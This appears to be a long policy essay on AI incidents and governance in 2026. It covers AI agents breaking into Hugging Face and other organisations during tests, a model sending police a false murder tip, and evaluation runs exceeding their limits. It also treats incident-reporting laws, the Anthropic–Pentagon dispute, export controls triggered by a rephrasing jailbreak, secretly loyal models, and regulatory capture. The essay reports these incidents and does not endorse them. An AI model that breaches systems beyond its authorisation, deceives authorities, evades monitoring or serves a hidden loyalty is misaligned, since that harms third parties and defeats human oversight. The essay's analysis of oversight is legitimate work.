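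An outside tester was the first to publish one further case. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported on its own tests of Claude Mythos 5. In nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the limits of the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) acknowledges. The institute found two unauthorised actions by GPT-5.6 Sol as well, according to OpenAI. (The institute had deliberately left the internet switched on, so it was reporting on its own arrangements as well as on the models.)

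### What the law requires companies to report

In 2025 almost no rules covered such cases. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, described the gap that April in *AI Behind Closed Doors*. The paper argued that companies would use their most advanced systems internally first, and that this use appeared to be ungoverned. One danger it discussed was that a small group could concentrate power without anyone detecting it. Balesni, one of the researchers OpenAI later dismissed, co-wrote the paper.

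The law has changed considerably since then:

| Rule | What the company must report | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; in urgent cases, a suitable authority such as the police |
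| California's SB 53 | A summary of catastrophic risks from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company sets | The Office of Emergency Services |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services |
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay"; under the code of practice, between two and 15 days, depending on the harm | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

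SB 53 comes closest to filling the gap that Apollo described, because it explicitly covers models that a company uses but has not released. But it defines critical safety incidents narrowly. Three of the four kinds involve death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to escape controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI might have had to report the Hugging Face break-in as the fourth kind, although its lawyers could have disputed nearly every part of the definition. The Philadelphia tip clearly falls outside the definition.

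None of the four kinds covers an executive's abuse of a model. An AI that secretly does what the chief executive asks has probably not deceived its developer in any legal sense.

The public doesn't receive these reports either. California exempts them from its public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymous, combined information once a year, starting in 2027. Confidentiality is useful because a detailed account of a break-in could help somebody repeat it, but it also means the state government could know about an incident months before voters did.

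European rules set more precise deadlines. Companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk, the AI Act's term for the danger of large-scale harm, must also track and report serious incidents (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). The code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Signatories then report their progress at least every four weeks until they have resolved the incident.

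All these deadlines start when the company discovers or becomes aware of the incident. Once Anthropic had found its first three cases, it told the organisations concerned in three days and the public in six, so a 15-day limit would have made no difference. Nearly all of the delay came before discovery. A company that monitors its models badly can therefore report an incident months after it happened without missing a deadline, and one that expects bad news has a reason not to look. It also isn't obvious when a company with thousands of employees has discovered something. One OpenAI team saw warning signs in late May, but the people responsible for responding didn't understand them until July.

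An insider running a secret project would know about it from the first day, so the deadline would start immediately. That insider would be best placed to meet the deadline but would not intend to.

### The European inquiry

OpenAI and Anthropic both told the European Commission about the break-ins before they told the public, according to an official cited in Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. On 2 August, two days after that article appeared, the AI Office gained the power to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models.

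The EU AI Office has substantial powers. It can demand information and fine a company for incomplete or misleading answers, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. If the answers aren't enough, it can run its own evaluation of a model, with access to the source code. By 26 August it had sent questions to more than 30 AI companies. Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) calls this the first regulatory move under the Act.

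OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over some documents voluntarily. Citing a Euronews report of 14 October, Constantin (2026) writes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. The office's questions covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models.

The companies' replies have not yet led to a case. On 6 December, 138 days after OpenAI's announcement, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was still assessing the replies and that formal investigations might open that month or in January. Any fine could be as much as 3% of a company's yearly sales.

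The companies may also argue that the Act doesn't apply. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service, but not testing in real-world conditions. The lawyers in Constantin's article think the exemption covers the companies' tests. Stanciuc writes that people familiar with the inquiry told Bloomberg the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Both views are defensible, because neither the exemption nor its exception seems to have been written for a test that reaches real companies by accident.

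The exemption makes sense for a university department trying out an idea, but less so for the world's most capable models, because their developers know least about them before release. Under the Act's preamble, a model also does not count as being on the market if the company uses it purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A company that kept its best model for its own research might therefore owe the AI Office little information about it.

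### What outsiders know on a given day

Suppose a company's private models are four months ahead of its public ones, and it takes two months to publish an account of anything that goes wrong. On 1 December, outsiders can test models as good as those the company was using on 1 August. They can also read about incidents up to 1 October, but they know nothing about October and November. If an incident involved a model that the company adopted in August or September, they have to take the company's word for what happened.

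If the length of the tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, then on 1 December the company's own agents can handle tasks twice as long as anything outsiders have tried. A legislator who asks an expert that day what AI could do for a plotter will get an answer about four months out of date.

A two-month delay would still leave time to stop some plots. With that delay, the public would have learned of Geneen's offer to the CIA in mid-September 1970, more than five weeks before the Chilean Congress voted. But a plot that needed only six weeks would be over before the first report appeared.

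Most of the delays in 2026 were longer than two months. The public learned of the Philadelphia tip after 83 days, of Anthropic's earliest case from April after at least 91, and of the January case after more than seven months. OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face break-in after ten days, but the warning signs from May became public only three months later, in its full report on 26 August. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) made them its headline that day.

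Regular reports still leave the public with out-of-date information. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, so even if each one were complete up to the day of publication, the newest would on average be between six weeks and three months old when someone consulted it.

The four-month lead is only an assumption, and for some models no such figure exists. OpenAI did not intend to release the research model behind the Hugging Face break-in, so waiting would not have given outsiders access to it. They could learn about it only from OpenAI or from people OpenAI let in.

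### Did disclosure work?

The companies' defenders have a good case. OpenAI went public two days after the alert, before it could have known the full extent of the damage. Anthropic reported break-ins that two of the victims had not noticed and might never have traced to the company. It then published a fourth case, even though this made its first search look careless. Both companies brought in outside investigators.

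OpenAI's candour also led to the discovery of other cases. Anthropic started its search two days after OpenAI's announcement, and no regulator had prompted it to look before then. When companies publish their failures, their competitors can check for the same problems.

Outsiders still depended on what the companies chose to publish. On 10 August dozens of members of Congress, led by Greg Casar, asked OpenAI and Anthropic for the logs of the incidents. Neither company released them, according to *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). In a second letter to Amodei, Casar (2026) complained that Anthropic had not said how many times in the past year its internally deployed models had acted outside their authorised limits. That number would be more useful to outsiders than any single report, because they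 could use it to judge whether the published cases were most of the total or a small part of it.

Casar also doubted that Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Anthropic partly concedes this, saying that real-time monitoring would have helped reveal the problem sooner. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it has since installed software that stops a model and alerts a person if the model tries to leave its test environment.

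Outsiders learned more than the companies chose to tell them. Hugging Face detected the break-in and announced it before OpenAI did. The UK institute published its own findings, and the Philadelphia police issued a statement about a case in which Anthropic's report named nobody. But in each case, the outsider ran a system that the models had touched or had been testing the models itself. The public learned what happened on OpenAI's own computers between May and early July only because OpenAI published it.

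That difference matters for a power grab. Accidents tend to affect other people's systems, and the companies' main reason to hide them is embarrassment. (Anthropic also had a draft prospectus before the SEC that summer, so hiding a serious incident could have caused it legal trouble.) A chief executive who was secretly training models to be personally loyal could keep all the work on the company's own machines, and would have a far stronger reason to hide it. In 2026, two companies reported accidents once they had found them, but that is poor evidence that either would report its own leader.

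Some of the new arrangements might still catch a leader who plans to seize power, if that leader can neither exempt a private project from monitoring nor control who reads the alerts. In 2026, OpenAI gave outside evaluators deep access. They found gaps in its monitoring of its internal agents, and OpenAI then widened that monitoring. But OpenAI could have refused them access, and a leader with such a plan would have good reason to refuse.

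A state that already receives a confidential summary of internal risks every three months could also require companies to list the models they use internally, the people who can command them and the number of times the models have exceeded their limits. An inspector could then check the list against the logs. No rule in force requires both the list and the inspection. Six AI companies have promised to hire outside auditors by the end of December, but there are no agreed standards for those auditors yet.

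### Record of the case

| | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic's cybersecurity tests | Philadelphia tip |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was done or hidden | Agents broke into Hugging Face during tests; staff had seen warning signs in May | Models entered four organisations' systems during tests | A model sent police a false tip about a murder |
| Delay to exposure | Ten days for OpenAI's role in the break-in; three months for the warning signs | At least three months for the earliest of the first three cases; more than seven for the fourth | 81 days until the police knew; 83 until the public did |
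| Who revealed it | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Anthropic, after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look | Anthropic and the police |
| What followed | Tighter controls; questions from Congress and the EU; no penalty so far | New monitoring; questions from Congress and the EU; no penalty so far | Criticism from the police; Anthropic suspended live internet access in its internal evaluations |

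## Anthropic and the Pentagon, 2026: what a government can do to a visible company

In August 2026, dozens of members of Congress asked Anthropic for the logs of its agents' break-ins, and the company did not release them. Two months earlier, the Commerce Department had used a single letter to make Anthropic switch off its most advanced models for every customer.

That letter was the government's second action against Anthropic that year. In February, President Trump had ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products because the company would not let the armed forces use them for two purposes. Officials have great power over a visible company, and they can use it for reasons that have little to do with how dangerous the company is.

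### The two uses Anthropic refused

The fullest account of how the dispute began is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 27 August 2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

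That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The Pentagon considered the bans unnecessary because military policy and legislation already covered both subjects, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance*.

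The bans were written terms that Anthropic had no technical way to enforce. It cannot see what the Pentagon asks Claude to do, and it cannot change or shut down a model after delivering it.

On 24 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the bans. He was threatening to label Anthropic a danger to national security while also treating it as essential.

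Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. Trump posted his order the next afternoon, before the deadline, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help with the transition. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation. He added that no company doing business with the armed forces could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence.

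### Two courts and two answers

The Pentagon relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March.

| | District court, San Francisco | Appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic challenged | A designation under one procurement law, Trump's order and Hegseth's wider ban | A designation under a second procurement law |
| Early ruling | 26 March: suspended all three | 8 April: refused to suspend it |
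| Main ruling | 27 August: the measures were unlawful | 25 September: the designation was lawful, by two votes to one |

Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it. The first designation law concerns adversaries who might sabotage a national security system. Emil Michael, an under secretary, wrote the Pentagon's justification, a four-page memo, only after Hegseth had announced the result. In it, he complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin thought this was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

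She didn't give Anthropic everything it asked for. She rejected its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. MeriTalk reported that she also left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier by lawful means.

The Pentagon told the appeals court that Lin's ruling did not settle the second case because the two designations were "distinct agency actions" (MLex, *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation*, 2026). The appeals court then ruled for the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing national security work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Judge Neomi Rao agreed with Katsas, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

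The model Katsas described would have something close to a secret loyalty. It would look normal but refuse the government's orders in cases its maker had chosen. The Pentagon had little evidence that Anthropic would build such a model. Lin noted that the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each new Claude model before using it, and that nobody had explained why those tests would not be enough. But such tests might well fail if a supplier were far ahead of everyone else. I think the appeals court described a real danger, but that Lin was probably right about why officials raised it in February.

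Both rulings stand for now, so the Pentagon may remove Claude from its systems and keep contractors from using it in Pentagon work, but it may not enforce Hegseth's ban on all other business with Anthropic. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

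### Eighteen days without Fable

The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, wherever they lived. To be sure of complying, the company switched both models off for everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

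The letter cited national security without giving details. Anthropic understood that someone had found a way around the safeguards that limit Fable's use for hacking. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) cites media reports that Amazon researchers had got the model to reveal information about software vulnerabilities by rephrasing a question, and that Amazon took this to the White House. Anthropic replied that the vulnerabilities were minor and that rival models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without any trick. Dozens of security executives signed a letter calling the capability a normal feature of any model that writes secure code.

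Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, was well placed to notice a problem, but it also sells competing models, so its motives were open to question. Such an investor can usefully monitor a company if a neutral party checks its reports.

In late June the government let a group of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on Fable 5, 18 days after imposing them, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) reported that Anthropic had agreed to steps that would make Fable's hacking abilities harder to abuse. According to Fortune (2026), Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests. "Alignment" here could mean that the model became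 safer or that the company became more willing to do what the government wanted.

Anthropic does not dispute that a government should be able to block an unsafe model. It wants a law that sets out a fair and open process based on technical facts, and it said the June order met none of those conditions.

### What each lever cost

| Lever | Cost to Anthropic | Would it work on a rogue group? |
|---|---|---|
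| Cancel contracts | Up to $200 million over two years | No, because it has none |
| Forbid other firms to deal with it | By its own forecast, billions of dollars in 2026; a court blocked the widest version | Only if officials can identify its suppliers |
| Restrict exports | 18 days without its most advanced models; no public figure | Probably not directly, but a cloud provider might obey an order to cut it off |
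| Compel it to supply the government | Nothing; Hegseth only threatened this | No |
| Denounce it publicly | Worried enquiries from more than 100 business customers | No, because it has no reputation to protect |
| Take its shares | Nothing so far | No, because it has none |
| Search, arrest and prosecute | Nothing; Trump only threatened this | Yes, once police know who and where its members are |

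Losing the contract mattered least, since by the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic was taking in almost $200 million a day. Hegseth's wider ban was far more dangerous, because so many large companies do some business with the armed forces. Anthropic told the court that if the measures took full effect, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and that its total revenue for 2026 would fall by "multiple billions of dollars". Lin's early ruling prevented most of these losses, but one partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

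Anthropic made these estimates as a litigant, so it had a strong incentive to make them large. The government answered that the company's valuation had risen during the dispute. Lin attributed the rise to her own order, which had kept the measures from taking effect.

In its prospectus, Anthropic warns investors that its position on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. Officials might, for example, enforce the rules more strictly against Anthropic than against companies they like. Nolan adds that Anthropic expects the Pentagon dispute to cause "significant reputational harm" however the courts rule, and that it lists possible nationalisation among its political risks.

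Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, thinks the filing may omit an important version of that last risk. The Constitution lets the government take private property, including shares, if it pays just compensation. In Porcaro's simplest example, the government could buy control of a company with 100 million shares worth $2 each for $200 million. Buying all of Anthropic that way would have cost about $1.4 trillion at the valuation it was then seeking, but Porcaro argues that the government might pay far less.

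Anthropic's share structure may offer one way to do that. The founders' special share and the Long-Term Benefit Trust's shares together control the company but carry no right to profits. It is unclear what a government would owe if it took only those shares, and a court might well decide that control is valuable in itself. The president would also need legal authority to take them. In 1952 the Supreme Court blocked President Truman's seizure of the country's steel mills because Congress had not given him that power.

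### Restraint or punishment

On an optimistic reading, the events of 2026 showed that a visible company is easy to restrain. Officials knew where to send the letter, and Anthropic obeyed it while publicly calling it wrong. A ministry's letter could not have stopped Aum Shinrikyo from producing sarin. In Anthropic's case, officials did not even need to find a hidden datacenter or persuade a foreign government to help.

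Visibility also gave Anthropic some protection. It could sue, and the courts made the government produce Michael's memo. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting their competitor. Lin suspended the February measures after 27 days, which is fast for a court, but agencies had begun carrying them out within hours.

But this reading depends on Anthropic's wish to remain a lawful business with customers and, soon, shareholders. An insider close to seizing power might ignore the letter. Officials would then need engineers, cloud companies or police to cut off the models, and would have to know which ones to target. That was easy in June because they were restricting two well-known products.

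A more worrying reading is that officials used their powers to punish a company for resisting them. Lin's findings support this reading of the February measures, since she concluded that the government wanted to make a public example of Anthropic. Trade associations told her that their members feared similar treatment. David Linthicum, a technology analyst quoted by Roytburg, said the June order could also make OpenAI hesitate to release its next model. A sensible chief executive might decide it is safest to give whoever holds office what they want.

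The two uses Anthropic refused make this worse, because an official planning a power grab would want to watch the public closely and to have weapons that don't need soldiers, who can refuse orders. There is no evidence that anyone at the Pentagon had such a plan, and the Pentagon asked only for lawful uses. But the government punished a company for keeping two limits that would be useful against one.

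Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations, and said that unelected technology executives should not determine the future of the armed forces. His supporters have a serious argument here, and it should matter to people who worry about insiders taking over decisions that belong to the state. If a company can forbid surveillance, it can later forbid the defence of an ally. Michael said Anthropic had suggested that the Pentagon telephone it for permission whenever it needed an exception, which seems impractical during a war.

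However, a supplier doesn't take command of the army by declining to sell it something. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another company. If officials had accepted, they would have kept full control of military decisions and Anthropic would have kept its limits. Instead, Trump ordered every federal agency to drop Anthropic, and Hegseth tried to stop other companies from dealing with it. Lin found that both measures were retaliation.

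The June order is harder to classify. Officials may have been genuinely alarmed by what Amazon showed them, and they withdrew the controls once Anthropic had made changes. But they published neither the evidence nor the standard they applied, so outsiders cannot tell whether it was a justified safety order or a second punishment. A company that has built something dangerous could exploit this secrecy by claiming that officials are persecuting it.

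### Could a government restrain a company it depends on?

All these levers depend on the government being able to manage without the company. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, argued in 2026 on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the government may lose this ability. She noted that people increasingly need AI to defend themselves against AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals in cars. Defenders already use AI to find and fix software flaws before attackers exploit them. They may also come to need it against fraud, propaganda and drones.

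Cotra agrees that the leading companies are only a few months apart and that their models are fairly interchangeable. She worries about what happens if AI begins to speed up AI research enormously. A three-month lead would then represent far more progress. For example, if capability by some measure doubles every four months, a company three months ahead has models about 1.7 times as capable as its rivals'. If capability doubles every two weeks, the same lead makes them about 90 times as capable.

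At that point, only the leading company's AI might be good enough to defend against that same AI. Police and armed forces would depend on one company, and if its models were loyal to the chief executive, Cotra writes, they would be like foreign double agents running the government. The company might also keep its best models to itself and use them to develop weapons. In either case, officials who sent it a letter like the 12 June letter would be threatening to switch off their own defences.

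In 2026 the government was far from that position. The personnel office blocked Claude on the day of Trump's order, and the Treasury removed it within a week. Even the SEC, which would soon be reviewing Anthropic's draft prospectus, told its staff to take Claude off its website. Hegseth boasted that he had many other suppliers, and two of them, OpenAI and xAI, had accepted the Pentagon's terms.

The Pentagon itself found the change harder. Hegseth had ordered Anthropic to keep supplying it for up to six months. In mid-June, 108 days after Trump's order, the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows to other models, so up to a third may still have relied on Claude. It also promised that it would "no longer be single-threaded to one AI provider", which implies it had relied on one. A military that needs more than three months to replace most of one supplier's software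 could not do so during a crisis, even with good alternatives available.

The government also made an exception for Anthropic's most capable model, Mythos. Anthropic announced it in April, less than six weeks after Trump had written "We don't need it, we don't want it". Within weeks, news reports said that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to deploy it, and Amodei was discussing it with senior White House officials. Lin took the government's interest as further evidence that it did not really fear sabotage. That interest also matters for Cotra's argument, because it suggests that officials become much less willing to boycott a company that has something its rivals lack.

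Even so, the Commerce Department cut off Mythos 5 two months later. Officials wanted the model but could evidently do without it for a while. Cotra would expect this when the leading companies are close together, so the case doesn't test her prediction about a company far ahead. It does show that the government's power over Anthropic depended partly on OpenAI and xAI staying competitive, which officials can't order them to do.

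The same rivals made it easier to punish Anthropic. A government with several good suppliers can restrain any one of them, but it can also switch to whichever objects least. If all the suppliers had refused to help with mass surveillance, Hegseth would have had to negotiate or do without their help.

Cotra proposes two rules, both of which would need an outsider to verify compliance. One would require companies to sell every model they use internally, so that no company could keep a much better one to itself. This would also have given the government more alternatives to Claude, though it would put dangerous models on the market sooner. The other would require companies to train their models to obey the law instead of the company, and to use internal controls to stop a chief executive from secretly changing this. That would help against a disloyal executive, but it would not have settled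 the dispute with the Pentagon, because the Pentagon was asking for lawful uses and Anthropic objected that the law had not caught up with AI.

### Record of the case

| | Pentagon dispute | Export controls |
|---|---|---|
| What was done or hidden | Officials cut Anthropic off from federal work after it refused two uses, and wrote their justification afterwards | The Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from two models without publishing its evidence |
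| Delay to exposure | None for Trump's order; at least a week for the Pentagon's memo | Hours for the order; days for Amazon's reported role |
| Who revealed it | Trump and Hegseth; later, Anthropic's lawsuit | Anthropic; later, reporters |
| What followed | One court ruled for Anthropic and another for the Pentagon; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing | Anthropic switched both models off, agreed to new safeguards and regained full access after 18 days |

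## Election spending, hearings and the White House Accord: testing for regulatory capture

On 29 September 2026, Amodei signed a safety agreement with President Trump, who seven months earlier had ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. The heads of Google, Meta and Nvidia also signed, as did Elon Musk for xAI and Greg Brockman for OpenAI. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the administration's new term for AI, commits each company to check its own models and bring in an outside auditor. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, circulated the draft.

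People reasonably suspect regulatory capture when an industry writes its own rules, but officials may have wanted the same rules anyway. In 1970, for example, the CIA helped ITT because both wanted Allende to lose, not because ITT had captured the agency.

### What would count as proof

The economist George Stigler gave the theory of regulatory capture its classic form in 1971. He argued that an industry offers politicians votes and campaign money in return for favorable regulation, such as subsidies or limits on new competitors. Dickinson (2026) quotes his conclusion in *Law Proofing the Future* that regulation is "acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit".

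The public puts up with this because each person loses little. Suppose a safety rule would cost five companies $1 billion each and save 260 million adults $40 each. The public would gain $10.4 billion and the companies would lose $5 billion, so the rule is worth having. Each company would still spend heavily to stop it, while hardly anyone would give up an afternoon to support a rule that saves them $40.

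Ernesto Dal Bó's *Regulatory Capture: A Review* (2006) distinguishes a narrow meaning of the term, in which a regulated monopoly manipulates the agency that supervises it, from a broad one, in which a special interest influences any kind of state action. Only the broad meaning fits American AI policy, because no federal agency has the specific job of supervising frontier AI companies.

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss complained in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014) that scholars diagnose capture too readily. They ask anyone who alleges it to say what the public interest required, and to show that policy moved away from that and towards what the industry wanted, and that the industry intended the change and did enough to have plausibly caused it. They also distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than it would be with no regulation, from weak capture, which makes a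 useful rule less useful.

Influence can reach officials in several ways:

- **Money:** politicians need campaign funds, or fear that the industry will fund their opponents.
- **Career prospects:** officials hope for a job in the industry, or have just left one. Dal Bó found the evidence mixed, since an official who wants such a job might also be strict in order to show off expertise.
- **Expertise:** officials cannot understand the technology without the companies' help.
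- **Shared outlook:** officials side with people they admire, know socially or consider their own kind.

None of this requires a bribe, as Ball (2025) also points out in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. Ball argues that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep competitors out.

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) is based on interviews with 17 experts on AI policy. Most worried about capture that would produce weak rules or none. Fifteen mentioned companies setting the agenda, 13 advocacy, ten influence over academics and nine control of information. Seven mentioned officials' regard for the industry's status. The findings are the opinions of a small group of informed people, and they predate the industry's large election committees.

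Regulatory capture matters even if nobody at a company is planning a power grab, because it would also weaken oversight of any insider who planned one later. Suppose outsiders still notice four in five plots and understand four in five of those, but friendly officials act in time against only two in five of the plots outsiders understand, down from four in five. Scrutiny would then stop about 26% of plots instead of 51%, which would offset a head start of about 1.3 to one instead of two to one.

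### Campaign money on both sides

Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes strict AI laws, started in August 2025 and said it had raised $125 million by the end of that year. Super PACs may spend without limit if they do not coordinate with candidates. The group's biggest backers were the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Brockman and his wife, Anna. Meta planned to spend about $65 million through its own committees, mainly on state races.

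Anthropic funded the other side, giving $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Two former members of Congress, one from each party, run the group. The gift was less than a sixth of what Leading the Future had raised in 2025, though Public First also sought other donors.

The early primaries of 2026 gave neither side a clear win. In North Carolina, a committee funded by Anthropic supported Representative Valerie Foushee, who narrowly won renomination. In Illinois, Leading the Future's Democratic arm supported Melissa Bean, who won, and Jesse Jackson Jr., who lost. Foushee was already in Congress and Bean had served there before, so both might have won without the help.

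Leading the Future's choice of targets is better evidence of what it wanted. The first was Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act as a state legislator and was running for Congress. Its advertisements had little to do with AI and attacked him over immigration enforcement work by Palantir, a data company where he had once worked. A legislator considering a similar bill in another state could see that it might draw the same kind of attack, whatever happened to Bores.

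The cryptocurrency industry had already tried this. Its committee, Fairshake, spent about $40 million in 2024 against Senator Sherrod Brown, who lost, and in 2025 Congress passed a digital currency law that the industry wanted. One of Fairshake's strategists later helped lead Leading the Future.

The committee openly says it wants one national policy and fewer state laws. Its backers also say that strict rules would help China overtake the United States. They may both believe this and profit from it. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue regulatory capture. If a legislator votes for a strict law that Anthropic supports and Leading the Future opposes, the two groups cannot both have bought the vote.

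Gifts to a president may matter more, because a president can act without Congress. The Brockmans gave $25 million to Trump's main super PAC in 2025, and a year later Brockman signed the Accord with Trump. Brockman has said he supports the administration's approach to AI, which could explain both the gift and the signature.

Musk went much further. He spent more than $250 million on the 2024 election, mostly to help Trump, and from January to May 2025 he led the administration's cost-cutting effort while he still ran xAI. No other insider has held comparable authority in the US government. But within days of leaving he quarrelled publicly with Trump, who threatened to cancel his companies' contracts. His money and position bought him extraordinary access, but not a president who had to do as he said. (By the September lunch they had made up, and Musk sat at Trump's left.)

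### People who changed sides

| Person | Earlier position | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| David Sacks | Partner at the venture capital firm Craft Ventures | Trump's AI adviser |
| Sriram Krishnan | Partner at Andreessen Horowitz | White House adviser on AI policy |
| Scott Kupor | Managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz | Director of the federal personnel office; vice chair of the White House AI task force |
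| Michael Kratsios | Managing director of Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers | Director of the White House science office |
| Elizabeth Kelly | Director of the US AI Safety Institute | Anthropic |
| Tarun Chhabra | National Security Council | Anthropic |

The armed forces have recruited from the industry too. In June 2025 the US Army made four technology executives lieutenant colonels in its reserve so they could advise it on new technology. They included Meta's chief technology officer and OpenAI's head of product.

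A government needs people who understand AI to regulate it well, and most of them have worked for a company that sells it or invests in it. That could innocently explain the industry ties of everyone in the table. The explanation is less reassuring in Kupor's case, because his former firm helped to fund Leading the Future while he helped to oversee the Accord. There is no evidence that he did the firm any favours, and he may simply share its opinions.

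The moves also did not protect everyone equally. Kelly and Chhabra had both worked for President Biden's administration, and hiring them did not visibly help Anthropic with President Trump's. Any value a company gets from such contacts can disappear when an election changes the administration.

### What executives asked Congress for

When Altman first testified in the Senate, in May 2023, he asked for more regulation than Congress has ever seriously considered. He proposed an agency that would license the most capable models, along with safety standards and independent audits. Two months later, Amodei asked senators for a testing and auditing system and for money to develop better tests.

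Altman made different requests when he testified to another Senate committee in May 2025. He said it would be "disastrous" to make companies get government approval before releasing a model, and warned that fifty different sets of state rules would be a burden. He and the other executives also wanted faster datacenter permits and more electricity.

| Request | Federal result by early December 2026 |
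|---|---|
| A licensing agency (Altman, 2023) | None |
| Required independent audits (Altman and Amodei, 2023) | No law; six companies promised audits in the Accord |
| Better tests for dangerous abilities (Amodei, 2023) | Government testing, mostly by agreement with the companies |
| Relief from differing state laws (Altman, 2025) | The Senate rejected a ban on state AI laws; Trump ordered officials to challenge some of them |
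| Faster datacenter permits (Altman and others, 2025) | Trump ordered this in July 2025 |

The requests that would have restrained the companies mostly failed, and the government went furthest in granting the one that helped them build, as Stigler would predict. But a president can speed up permits by signing an order, whereas a licensing agency needs an act of Congress, and Congress passes few laws on any subject. Dickinson cites a count of more than 150 AI bills in the 2023–2024 Congress, but that Congress enacted no general law on frontier models.

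Altman's change of mind is harder to interpret. By 2025 a Chinese company, DeepSeek, had released a model close to the best American ones, and the United States had a president who disliked regulation. Altman may have concluded that licensing would help China, or seen that he no longer needed to offer it. A public statement that fits both explanations doesn't provide the evidence of intent that Carpenter and Moss's test requires.

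Senators heard from former insiders as well as executives. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analyses the *Oversight of AI* hearings, which included one in September 2024 on "insiders' perspectives". Its witnesses included Toner, whom OpenAI's staff had helped to force off the board, and a former OpenAI researcher. Congress therefore had warnings from people with no reason to please the companies, but did not act on them.

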